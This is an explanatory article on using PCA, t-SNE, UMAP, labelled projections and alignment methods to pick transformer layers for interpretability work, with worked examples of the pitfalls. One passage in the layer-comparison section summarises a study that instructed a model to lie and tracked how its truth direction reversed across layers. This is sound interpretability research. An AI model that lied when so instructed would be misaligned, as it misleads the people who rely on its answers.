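# Using layer-wise activation projections to choose which layers to study for interpretability

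## Why does a researcher have to choose among a model's layers?

A large language model has dozens of layers, and several of the methods for studying a layer closely are slow or take a lot of computation. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal computation, can use layer-wise activation projections to choose where to start. A projection is a two- or three-dimensional plot of the numbers that the network computes at one layer. Making one takes little computation, so researchers plot every layer and compare the results. If the true and false statements in a test set fall on opposite sides of the plot at layer 14 but are mixed together at layer 3, layer 14 looks like the better place to start.

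### Layers, token positions and the residual stream

A language model splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, these vectors go through a stack of layers, often called blocks. Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, and each position can usually draw only on itself and earlier ones. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores are used to choose the next token.

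Neither part replaces the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that for one token position at layer ℓ:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

This running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers, and as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that layers can pass information to each other only through this channel.

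An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position for a given input. In the smallest model that Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), with 8 billion parameters, there are 32 layers and each residual-stream activation has 4,096 numbers. The largest has 126 layers and 16,384 numbers. (Papers count differently. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) gives the 8-billion model 33 layers, presumably because it counts the initial token vectors as one.)

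To study one layer, a researcher runs a set of inputs through the model, picks a token position in each, often the last, and stacks the activation vectors into a table with one row per input and one column per vector dimension. *TopoSteer* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026) used about 700 pairs of prompts on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which makes a table of about 1,400 rows by 4,096 columns for each layer. Tables grow much larger when the researcher keeps every token. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo, 2025) ran 64 passages of 2,048 tokens through LLaMa-7B and recorded activations at six points in each of its 32 layers. This produced 192 tables of 131,072 rows each, and the team shortened the vectors from 4,096 numbers to 512 before plotting them.

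### What the closer methods cost

A **probe** is a simple classifier, usually linear, that learns to predict a property from a layer's activations. If it succeeds on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry information about the property. Probing every layer takes little compute, because one run of the model on an input produces activations at all 32 layers. The researcher can save them and then fit a small classifier for each layer.

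**Steering** means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs, in order to change its behaviour. A common method starts from contrast pairs, two inputs that differ in the property under study and as little as possible in anything else. The researcher averages the activations for each class, subtracts one average from the other, and adds this mean difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream. The effect depends heavily on the layer where the vector is added. Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama-8B towards conscientious answers at one layer at a time. The score stayed near the unsteered model's at early layers, rose at layer 15, and fell below the unsteered score at some other layers. Sun, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *LayerNavigator*, warn that a bad choice of layer can also damage the model's fluency.

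Finding a good layer for steering by trial and error takes far more work than fitting a probe, because each trial requires generating text and grading it. Layer and steering strength also interact. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) reports that for some concepts, a small change in either one causes a steep drop in performance, so a coarse search can miss the best setting.

**Activation patching** tests whether a model's output depends on a particular activation. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs the model on a "clean" input and on a "corrupted" one that differs in a targeted way, and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the corrupted input again, replacing the activation at one layer and position with its clean counterpart. If the output moves back towards the clean answer, that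 activation carried information the answer depends on.

Each layer and position has to be patched in its own run. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) puts the number of runs on the order of n × k, for n inputs and k places to patch. For 100 prompts of 50 tokens and 32 layers, that is 160,000 runs. Patching every layer is sometimes feasible. The experiments in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) covered every layer of four models, with three components per layer and 215 test cases, and took between a few hours and about a day per model on a single data-centre GPU. But the smallest of those models had 1.7 billion parameters, and the experiments did not patch each token separately. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of all the patches at once, which reduces the number of runs to the order of n. It is less reliable, however.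 Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found in *AtP* that it overlooks some components that matter, and they proposed corrections.

A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that a person can understand each one. A standard SAE covers only one place in one layer, so covering the whole model requires training many. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) trained 36 standard SAEs on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model. Each took 20 hours on one GPU, which adds up to a month of GPU time. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) used smaller training runs, which took about three hours each on four of Google's TPU chips.

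Covering every layer of a larger model takes a great deal of computing power and storage. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at every layer of two Google models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The project used more than a fifth of the computing power that had gone into training GPT-3, and it stored about 20 pebibytes of activations. It produced over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates, which is far more than anyone will read. Even with these resources, the team had to choose among layers. They trained their widest SAEs, with about a million features each, at only three layers of each model, and they covered a 27-billion-parameter model at only three of its 46 layers.

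The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of a newer model family and required about 110 petabytes of storage. But it offers the full range of dictionary sizes at only four layers per model, at roughly 25, 50, 65 and 85% of the depth (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025).

Researchers often avoid the choice by studying layers at fixed depths. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs* samples five evenly spaced layers from each of the 104 language models it compares. But the interesting layer may lie elsewhere. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), the available SAE for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 was for layer 50, but steering gave better results at layer 33.

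### Several layers at once

So far the cost has grown in step with the number of layers. It grows much faster when the researcher wants to intervene at several together. Choosing K layers out of L gives "L choose K" possible sets, and for the Llama 3 models the numbers are these:

| Model | Layers | Sets of two | Sets of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 496 | 4,960 |
| 70 billion | 80 | 3,160 | 82,160 |
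| 405 billion | 126 | 7,875 | 325,500 |

Each set of layers needs its own steered runs, and trying five steering strengths multiplies the number of runs by five. According to Sun and colleagues, a researcher can test single layers on held-out data, but steering at one layer brings limited improvement, and there are too many sets to test them all.

SAEs that span several layers have a milder version of the problem. McDougall and colleagues note that the computation for a straightforward implementation grows with the square of the number of layers, though they used specialised code to make the growth close to linear.

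### The idea, in order

The proposal is to spend little on all the layers and a lot on a few:

1. Run the model once on each input and save the activations at every layer.
2. Project each layer's table to two or three dimensions.
3. Shortlist the layers where the inputs group by the property of interest.
4. Test those layers by other means, such as steering or patching.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) shows roughly how many runs a shortlist of layers can save, although it ranked layers by a numerical separation score rather than from plots. A full sweep took 110 steered runs, compared with five for the top-ranked layer alone and 15 for the top three. In the most common set-up, where the steering vector comes from activations averaged over tokens, steering at the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 89% of the improvement available at the best layer, and testing the top three recovered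 a median of 100%. The ranking was less reliable when the vectors came from the last token alone.

A shortlist of layers saves little time with probes, and perhaps a day when patching a small model. It is most useful when each layer needs its own SAE, when steering involves several layers, or when a person has to examine the results by hand.

### Three things "this layer matters" can mean

Step 3 assumes that a layer with visible groups is worth studying, but that depends on what the researcher wants to know. They may want to find a layer where the information is *present*, meaning that someone could recover it from the activations. They may want the layer where the model *first computes* it, or a layer from which later computation *uses* it, so that changing it there changes the output.

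A transformer can compute a piece of information at one layer and use it at a later one, while the residual stream carries it through the layers between and after. Suppose a 32-layer model receives a film review, and at the review's last token the MLP in layer 10 adds a vector that marks the review as negative. No later layer removes the vector, so the information is present at that token from layer 10 to layer 32. The model uses it at layer 20, where an attention head copies it to the position where the model will produce its verdict. A plot of the last token's activations at layer 25 could still separate negative reviews cleanly from positive ones, but steering at that token and layer would not change the verdict, because the attention head has already copied the information.

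Elhage and colleagues explain that information stays in the residual stream unless another layer actively deletes it. They saw hints that some components do delete information, by adding the negative of what is already there. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) describes how attention heads can recover information from a token many layers after an earlier layer put it there.

The choice of layer can also depend on the token position. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B a few sums whose answers were all one too high and asked it to continue the pattern. In the patching experiments, layers 32, 36 and 39 stood out at the final equals sign, and layers 35 and 38 stood out at the answers in the example sums.

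A plot of the residual stream gives evidence that a property is present at that layer. The first layer at which groups appear is only a hint about where the model computes the property, since attention may have brought the information from another position where an earlier layer had computed it. The groups may also appear gradually. Lieberum and colleagues observe that a single attention or MLP part typically contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so neighbouring layers have much in common and their plots will often look alike.

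Researchers can get closer to the computation itself by recording a part's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. Ning and colleagues did this for attention and the MLP at two of their six recording points. Likewise, in patching, replacing an MLP's output tests what that MLP contributed, while replacing the whole residual stream tests everything that has accumulated at that position so far.

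### From image networks to language models

Researchers were looking at layers this way before the transformer existed. In *DeCAF* (2013), Donahue, Jia and colleagues plotted activations from an eight-layer image-recognition network, a close copy of the 2012 ImageNet winner. They used t-SNE, a method that tries to keep each point's near neighbours near it in the plot, and coloured the images by broad categories such as indoor and outdoor scenes. The categories formed no clear groups in the first pooling layer, near the input, but they did in the sixth layer, even though nobody had trained the network on them. The groups also appeared with a separate collection of scene photographs.

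Donahue and colleagues also tested the layers by training simple classifiers on the activations to recognise objects in a different image collection. With one type of linear classifier, accuracy was 77.1% at layer 5, 84.8% at layer 6 and 83.2% at layer 7, so the last hidden layer was not the best. They left out everything before layer 5 because they thought early layers were unlikely to hold richer information about meaning. The most striking contrast in their plots, between the first pooling layer and the sixth layer, therefore rested on the plots alone.

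*Learning Intermediate Features of Object Affordances with a Convolutional Neural Network* (2020) also used t-SNE, applying it to the second-to-last layer of a network that had learned what people can do with objects. Living things, vehicles and physical spaces formed visible groups, but small items were scattered across the whole plot. The authors thought this was probably because the plot had only two dimensions.

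By 2025, Ning and colleagues were applying the approach across the layers of language models, using principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most, and UMAP, a relative of t-SNE. Their plots look similar to the older ones but need to be interpreted differently because the networks differ. In the 2013 network, each layer's output replaced the one before, so any grouping at layer 7 had gone through layer 7's own computation. A transformer layer adds its output to what came before, so a grouping at layer 20 may have been added by layer 10 and not changed since.

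## How does a projection turn one layer's activations into a picture?

A layer's table has thousands of columns and a flat plot has two axes, so a projection must drop nearly all of the numbers. The methods differ in how they determine what to keep. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP use only the activations. The mean difference and the Fisher discriminant use the class labels to find a direction that separates the classes, and the logit lens uses the model's own output matrix. A concept that is clearly visible in one projection of a layer can be missing from another projection of the same layer.

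### Principal component analysis

PCA takes a table of n activations, x₁ to xₙ, each with d numbers. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the average activation, m, from every row, so that the cloud of points is centred on zero.
2. Form the covariance matrix, C = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − m)(xᵢ − m)ᵀ, which has d rows and d columns. Each entry on the diagonal is the variance of one dimension. Each of the others measures how strongly two dimensions rise and fall together.
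3. Find the leading eigenvectors of C. Along any direction v of length 1, the variance of the data is vᵀCv. The first eigenvector, v₁, is the direction that makes this as large as possible, and its eigenvalue, λ₁, is the variance there. The second, v₂, is the direction of greatest variance among those at right angles to v₁.
4. Plot each activation at the coordinates v₁ · (xᵢ − m) and v₂ · (xᵢ − m).
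5. Divide λ₁ + λ₂ by the sum of all the eigenvalues. This is the explained variance, the share of the total variance that the plot retains.

These steps don't use class labels. The researcher colours the points by class afterwards, so if the colours separate, the difference between the classes must be among the largest in the data.

De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* that PCA keeps the most variance of any linear map to two numbers, but this may still be a very small share of the total. They took 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, which a language model had turned into vectors of 768 numbers. The first two components held 6.6% of the variance and the PCA plot was a blur, although t-SNE and UMAP plots of the same vectors showed clusters for topics such as video games and mathematics. For gene activity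 in mouse brain cells, the first two components held 49.1% of the variance after preprocessing, and the plot clearly showed the three major classes of cell.

Points that overlap in the first two components can be far apart along the third. This happened to one group of people in the same review's plots of human genetic data. Researchers therefore often plot later components in pairs as well. Ning and colleagues reduced language model activations to six components and plotted all 15 pairs.

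They also skipped the centring in step 1 to keep the origin in place. Without centring, the matrix in step 2 becomes C + mmᵀ, which adds |m|² along the direction of the average activation m. If the average is far from zero, the first axis mostly points towards it and shows little about how the inputs differ. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, centred each dataset before plotting true and false statements. A few extremely long activation vectors can also dominate the leading axes, and the usual correction is to rescale the vectors first.

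### t-SNE and UMAP

To keep near neighbours together, t-SNE first turns distances into neighbour probabilities. For a point i, the probability of picking j as its neighbour is

p(j|i) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖² / 2σᵢ²),

where k runs over all the other points. The width σᵢ differs from point to point. The algorithm sets it so that the entropy of the probabilities equals log₂ of a number called the perplexity, which the researcher chooses. Perplexity works roughly as a count of neighbours. If a point had 30 equally close neighbours and everything else were far away, each would get a probability of 1/30 and the perplexity would be 30. Typical values are between 5 and 50.

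Averaging the two directions gives each pair one value, pᵢⱼ = (p(j|i) + p(i|j)) / 2n. The algorithm then computes a matching value qᵢⱼ from the positions y in the plot, proportional to 1 / (1 + ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖²) and scaled so that all the q values sum to one. It moves the points step by step to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ). The divergence is high when near neighbours (large p) end up far apart in the plot (small q). A pair that was originally far apart has a p close to zero and adds almost nothing to the divergence directly. Such pairs move apart in the plot because the q values must sum to one, and the divergence hardly depends on their original distance.

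UMAP builds a graph instead. *UMAP* (2018), the paper that introduced it, links each point to its k nearest neighbours, where k is the setting usually called n_neighbors. The weight of a link is

w = exp(−max(0, d − ρᵢ) / σᵢ).

Here d is the distance to the neighbour and ρᵢ is the distance to the closest neighbour, which therefore gets a weight of 1. The algorithm chooses σᵢ so that a point's weights sum to log₂ k. If two points have weights w and w′ for each other, the link between them has weight w + w′ − ww′.

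In the plot, similarity falls with distance D as r = 1 / (1 + αD^(2β)), and the algorithm minimises a cross-entropy between the two sets of weights:

Σ [w log(w/r) + (1 − w) log((1 − w)/(1 − r))].

The first term pulls linked points together and the second pushes unlinked points apart. A small n_neighbors shows fine detail but tends to break the plot into many pieces, while a large one shows the broad shape and averages out the detail. The other main setting, min_dist, fixes α and β, which control how tightly points can pack. The *UMAP* paper calls it "an essentially aesthetic parameter". According to de Bodt and colleagues, UMAP also pulls neighbours together more strongly than t-SNE does, so its clusters look more compact on the same data.

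t-SNE and UMAP can both produce different layouts from different starting positions, and their axes have no meaning. At low settings, they can also show clusters that aren't in the data. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) reports that t-SNE with a perplexity of 2 produced what looked like dramatic clusters from 500 random points in 100 dimensions. The UMAP paper advises particular care with fewer than 500 samples.

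### Why cluster sizes and gaps carry little meaning

The size of a cluster in the plot is uninformative because the width σᵢ is set separately for each point. σᵢ is small in a dense cluster and large in a loose one, so each point ends up with about the same effective number of neighbours. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other, the two came out about the same size.

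Gaps between clusters are no more reliable. The same article used three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. A perplexity of 50 reproduced this spacing well, but at lower values the clusters looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the perplexities tested reproduced the spacing.

Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, trace part of the problem to the formula for p(j|i). Adding a constant c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by exp(−c / 2σᵢ²), so the factor cancels. The probabilities don't change, so neither do the layouts that t-SNE could converge to.

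Suppose that squared distances are 1 within a cluster and 9 between clusters, so that points in different clusters are three times as far apart as points in the same cluster. Adding 100 to each squared distance makes them 101 and 109, and the ratio of the distances falls from 3 to 1.04. Points in the same cluster are now almost as far apart as points in different clusters, but the t-SNE plot would be identical.

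Their theorem covers any dataset with at least two points in each cluster. It uses the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and compares a point's average distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Every such dataset has an "impostor", a second dataset with exactly the same possible t-SNE plots but a silhouette score that is an arbitrarily small fraction of the original's. The team built an impostor from gene data on 2,638 cells, and its plot was very hard to tell from the original's. UMAP also discards some information about distances, because it subtracts ρᵢ, the distance from point i to its nearest neighbor. Adding a constant to all distances therefore leaves d − ρᵢ and the whole graph unchanged.

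The plots still correctly show which points are close to which, because an impostor keeps the order of every point's neighbours. Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, proved that t-SNE recovers clusters that are well separated in the original data. But clear clusters in a plot don't imply well-separated clusters in the data. Two layers can give equally clean t-SNE plots even when the classes are far apart at one and barely apart at the other, which is the difference that someone choosing a layer wants to see.

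Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*. Based on earlier user studies and benchmarks, they conclude that t-SNE and UMAP are suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They recommend PCA or multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances, for judging how well labelled classes separate, or how far apart or dense clusters are. Their advice on outliers is doubtful, because Bergam and colleagues proved that a t-SNE plot cannot place one point extremely far from all the others, and found in experiments that distant outliers often disappeared into a cluster.

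Even specialists often misuse projections. Of the 136 visual analytics papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 75 used t-SNE, and more than 40% of the 136 gave no reason for their choice of method.

### Projections that use the labels

A researcher who already has labels can use them to choose the projection axis, rather than relying on the classes to differ along a leading axis. The simplest labelled projection uses the mean difference from steering, δ = μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₀ and μ₁ are the two class averages. Each activation x becomes one number, δ · x, and the researcher can plot these numbers as two histograms, one per class.

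The mean difference ignores how much the activations vary within each class. The Fisher discriminant corrects for this by using the direction

w = Σ_W⁻¹ δ,

where Σ_W is the within-class covariance, the covariance matrix of the activations after subtracting each one's own class average. Multiplying by its inverse gives less weight to directions in which members of the same class differ a lot. Of all single directions, w has the largest ratio of between-class to within-class variance.

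For example, suppose activations have two dimensions and the class averages differ by 2 in each, but the within-class variance is 1 in the first dimension and 25 in the second. The mean difference weights both dimensions equally, so noise in the second obscures the signal in the first. If the activations are normally distributed and the classes are equal in size, a cut-off halfway between the projected averages classifies 65% of activations correctly. The Fisher direction gives the second dimension a twenty-fifth of the weight of the first, which raises accuracy to 85%.

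In a real model, Σ_W has thousands of rows and columns, and it has no inverse when there are fewer examples than dimensions. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) use a standard remedy, replacing Σ_W⁻¹ with (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives back the mean difference, and a smaller one corrects more strongly for the spread.

They tested the whole range on truthfulness and sentiment in three language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random one without it. On held-out examples, AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 when λ was near the average within-class variance, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain mean difference. A histogram along the mean difference at these layers would therefore have made the concepts look much less distinct than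 they were. For steering, however, the better directions lay closer to the mean difference.

Using labels to choose the projection can also separate the classes in ways that don't hold beyond the sample. With 1,400 activations of 4,096 numbers each, some direction will almost always separate any labelling perfectly, even a random one. If λ is close to zero, the Fisher direction removes nearly all the variation within each class in the sample, so each class collapses to nearly a single point. Researchers therefore need to compute the direction from one set of inputs and plot the activations from another.

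The correction may not carry over to new material either, because Σ_W describes one dataset. Marks and Tegmark used it only when testing on held-out statements from the same dataset, and used the plain mean difference for other datasets.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes its directions from the model. In a normal run, the model rescales the last layer's activation and then applies the output matrix. Since activations in the residual stream have the same length at every layer, a researcher can do the same at layer ℓ:

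score of token t = U_t · norm(h(ℓ)),

where U_t is the output matrix's row for token t and norm is the model's final rescaling. The result is a ranked list of words, and the difference between two tokens' scores gives a single number to plot. Marks and Tegmark used this operation while the model was judging whether statements were true. For one group of activations that influenced the answer, the top tokens were "true", "True" and "TRUE", so these activations already held the verdict in the form of a word.

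The method works only for concepts that correspond to tokens the model might produce. Training fits the output matrix to the last layer's activations, so when an early layer gives a meaningless list of tokens, the information may still be there in a form that the matrix cannot decode.

| Projection | Needs labels? | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| PCA | No | In which directions do the activations vary most? |
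| t-SNE, UMAP | No | Which activations are near neighbours? |
| Mean difference | Yes | Where does each activation lie along the line between the class averages? |
| Fisher discriminant | Yes | Which direction best separates the classes, given the spread within them? |
| Logit lens | No | Which tokens does this layer already favour? |

### When does a concept show in a PCA plot?

PCA ranks directions by variance, so it is possible to work out how strong a concept must be before it appears. Take two equally common classes, such as true and false statements. Along one direction their averages lie at +a and −a, and within each class the activations spread around the average with standard deviation s. An activation's position is then ±a plus a deviation that averages zero. The overall mean is also zero, and the variance along this direction is

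a² + s².

Other directions carry nuisance features, properties that vary in the data and the activations but are not under study, such as topic or sentence length. Suppose these are uncorrelated with the concept, and call their two largest variances N₁ and N₂. A two-dimensional plot has room for the two directions of greatest variance, so the concept appears only if

a² + s² > N₂.

Marks and Tegmark reason similarly. They call a feature salient if the data have high variance along its direction, and they expect PCA plots to show the salient features.

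If the deviations follow a normal distribution and a linear classifier divides the classes at zero, its accuracy is Φ(a/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This accuracy does not depend on the nuisance variances.

As an invented example of how this affects a series of plots, suppose s = 0.5, N₁ = 4 and N₂ = 3 at every layer, and a grows by 0.1 per layer.

| Layer | a | Variance along the concept direction | In the plot? | Classifier accuracy |
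|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | No | 84.1% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.25 | No | 97.7% |
| 16 | 1.6 | 2.81 | No | 99.93% |
| 17 | 1.7 | 3.14 | Yes, on the second axis | 99.97% |
| 20 | 2.0 | 4.25 | Yes, on the first axis | 99.997% |

At layer 16 both axes show nuisance features, and the two classes lie on top of each other. At layer 17 the classes form two separate groups, with averages nearly seven within-class standard deviations apart. Between these layers, a rises by the same small amount as at every other layer, and the classifier was already right 97.7% of the time at layer 10. Someone looking only at the plots would probably conclude that the model works out the concept at layer 17. The explained variance would not help them spot the mistake, since the variance on the second axis only goes from 3 to 3.14.

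A concept can also appear in the picture without growing. If a stays at 1.6 and N₂ falls from 3 to 2.7 between two layers, the concept direction, at 2.81, moves into second place.

In real activations, the concept can be correlated with a nuisance feature. The principal components are then mixtures of the two, and the change is more gradual. With a covariance of 0.3 between the concept and the second nuisance direction, the concept makes up 3% of the second axis (by squared weight) at a = 1 and 35% at a = 1.6, but it still rises quickly to 61% at a = 1.7.

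Rare concepts are harder to see. If one class makes up a share p of the inputs and the class averages are still 2a apart, the variance becomes 4p(1 − p)a² + s². In the example above, the concept appears once a passes 1.66 if the classes are equal in size, but a has to reach 2.76 if one class makes up 10% of the inputs.

The researcher can lower the threshold by plotting more components or by choosing inputs that vary less in other ways. If better-matched inputs reduced N₂ from 3 to 1, the concept would be visible at a = 1 with no change in the model. Marks and Tegmark had to restrict their inputs in a similar way for statements such as "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". They used only numbers between 51 and 99, because when the numbers went as low as one, differences in their size dominated the leading components.

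## How can the layers of a network be compared in the same view?

A researcher can check whether two classes separate at layer 14 by fitting a projection to that layer alone. But comparing the positions of points across separate plots for layers 13, 14 and 15 can be misleading, because each plot has its own axes. A group may appear on the left of one plot and on the right of the next even if it hasn't moved in the model.

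### Why separate plots don't line up

PCA does not fix which way an axis points. If v₁ is the direction of greatest variance, the data has the same variance along −v₁, and the software's choice between them is more or less arbitrary. Two nearly identical layers can therefore produce plots that are mirror images of each other.

The axes can also swap between layers. Suppose topic has a variance of 4 at layers 12 and 13, while the variance of sentiment rises from 3.9 to 4.1. Topic then moves from the horizontal axis to the vertical axis, and the cloud seems to make a quarter turn, although the activations have hardly changed. When variances are this close, sampling noise can also leave the axes at any angle in between. *Visualizing Neural Networks with the Grand Tour* (Li, Zhao and Scheidegger, 2020) describes a similar problem in the last layer of image classifiers, where the first two components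 were not much better than the third.

UMAP and t-SNE plots are even harder to match up, since the whole layout can change between runs. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and plotted its last layer after each round of training. The network began to settle at round 30, but the t-SNE and UMAP plots for rounds 30, 31 and 32 still looked quite different. Plots of neighbouring transformer layers can also look different even though the layers are very similar.

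This matters when the researcher wants to follow a group of inputs through the layers, compare how spread out the inputs are at each layer, or check whether the model represents a concept along the same direction in every layer. It doesn't affect whether the classes separate within one plot.

### Four ways to get a common view

The simplest way to compare layers in the same view is to pool the activations from every layer and fit one PCA to all of them. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) does this for a model's token vectors and its final-layer activations. It also gives both plots the same axis limits, because otherwise the plotting software would scale each set of points to fill its frame and hide a real difference in spread.

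Pooling has a cost, which the covariance matrix makes clear. If each of L layers contributes the same number of activations, the pooled matrix is

C = (1/L) Σ C_ℓ + (1/L) Σ (m_ℓ − m)(m_ℓ − m)ᵀ,

where C_ℓ and m_ℓ are the covariance and the average activation at layer ℓ, and m is the average over all layers. The first sum describes how inputs differ within a layer. The second describes how the layers' averages differ from each other, and it can easily be the larger of the two. If the average activation moves one unit per layer in a straight line through 32 layers, the variance along that line is (32² − 1)/12, or about 85. In the previous section's invented example, the concept had a variance of only 4.25 when it reached the first axis. A pooled plot may therefore mostly show which layer each point came from.

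Subtracting each layer's own average before pooling removes the second sum, but the first can still rank a concept too low if it varies strongly at only some layers. For example, a concept with a variance of 4.25 at eight layers and 0.25 at the other 24 has an average variance of 1.25, so a nuisance feature with a variance of 3 at every layer outranks it. If those eight layers had their own plots, the concept would be on the first axis.

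Another remedy is to fit the axes at one layer and use them at all the others. In *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026) fitted a 50-component PCA to the token vectors that enter the first layer, averaged over each prompt, and applied it unchanged at every later layer. The paths in such a plot only partly reflect actual distances, despite the paper's argument that they do, because a projection onto fixed axes can shrink distances and removes anything that later layers add at right angles to those axes. Token vectors before the first layer contain no context, so their axes are risky for studying something the model works out from context.

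Fitting the axes at a late layer has the opposite problem because an earlier layer may represent the same distinction along another direction. The direction can also depend on the prompt. In *Representations in Motion*, Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and instructed it either to answer honestly or to lie. For each instruction, they computed the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements at every layer. The two directions were roughly parallel at first, then became perpendicular, and were nearly opposite by the later layers. Projecting the lying runs onto the honest direction alone would make the true and false statements seem to merge partway through the network and then separate again with their positions reversed. Yang and colleagues used PCA to plot the activations but measured the angles in the full activation space,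 so the result does not depend on the projection.

They also used labelled axes to follow individual prompts. One axis ran from false to true statements, one from lying to honest instructions, and one from failed to successful lies. The paths of three example prompts started close together and diverged from around layer 9. According to Yang and colleagues, this kind of divergence coincides with the start of the rotation in the averages. Labelled axes are easier to interpret than principal components, but they only show distinctions the researcher thought to include.

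Orthogonal Procrustes analysis keeps a separate table for each layer and rotates one onto another. Let X and Y hold the activations of the same inputs at two layers, one input per row. The method finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖², with QᵀQ = I.

The solution is Q = UVᵀ, where UΣVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of XᵀY. Q leaves every distance and angle within X unchanged, so it cannot create or destroy a cluster. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), the method requires two spaces with the same number of dimensions, a way to pair the points, and a linear relation between the spaces. The residual stream meets the first two requirements automatically.

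When there are fewer inputs than dimensions, a rotation can line up even unrelated activations fairly well. The researcher should therefore fit Q on one set of inputs and apply it to another. *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) fits the rotation on part of the training data and applies it to validation data. The paper compares a layer's work to solving a Rubik's cube, where turning the whole cube gives a better view but only turning its faces makes progress. Procrustes removes the equivalent of turning the whole cube, which is a rotation applied to all the activations together.

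Whether those rotations matter depends on the network. Li, Zhao and Scheidegger describe a layer that only reverses the sign of its two inputs. If its output is plotted on the previous layer's axes, every point moves to the opposite side of the origin, although the points' arrangement is the same. They regard rotations as much less important than scaling and nonlinear changes, which is reasonable for their image classifiers because each layer has its own weights for reading the previous layer. In a transformer, many layers read from and add to one residual stream, and a rotation changes what an attention head finds along the direction it reads. Using Procrustes to align the lying and honest runs could undo the reversal that Yang and colleagues discovered.

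The computation for Procrustes alignment grows with the cube of the number of dimensions. *Comparing Deep Neural Nets with UMAP Tour* (Li and Scheidegger, 2021) therefore uses UMAP to reduce each layer to 15 dimensions before aligning the layers. It keeps more than two dimensions because a flat plot loses too much information. At one layer of the image network GoogLeNet, UMAP's error kept falling until it had about eight dimensions.

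Aligned UMAP lays out all the layers together. *How to use AlignedUMAP*, from the documentation for the widely used umap-learn program, presents it as the most thorough of three options. The simplest is to fit each layer separately and align the finished plots with Procrustes. Another is to start each layout from the positions in the previous one. Aligned UMAP instead adds a penalty when the same input lands in different places in nearby plots. A stronger penalty gives steadier positions but a worse layout at each layer. Because the penalty works against abrupt changes, it may pull groups towards their positions in neighbouring plots and make them seem to emerge more gradually than they do. This could make it harder to identify the layer where groups first appear.

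| Method | What the researcher can compare | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| One PCA for all layers | Position and spread on the same axes | Concepts that are strong at only a few layers |
| Axes from one layer | Movement along fixed directions | Differences that lie along other directions elsewhere |
| Procrustes | The arrangement of the same inputs | Rotations that affect later layers |
| Aligned UMAP | Groups of neighbours in steady positions | Abrupt changes, and most distances |

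### Long vectors and first tokens

Activations also differ in length from layer to layer, which can distort a shared view. *Transformer Block Coupling and its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (2024) reports that length grows roughly exponentially through the layers of most of the models it covers, and that this growth comes from training. Even modest growth has a large effect on a pooled PCA because variance scales with the square of length. If activations grow by 5% per layer and are otherwise alike, those at layer 32 are 4.5 times as long as those at layer 1 and have 21 times the variance.

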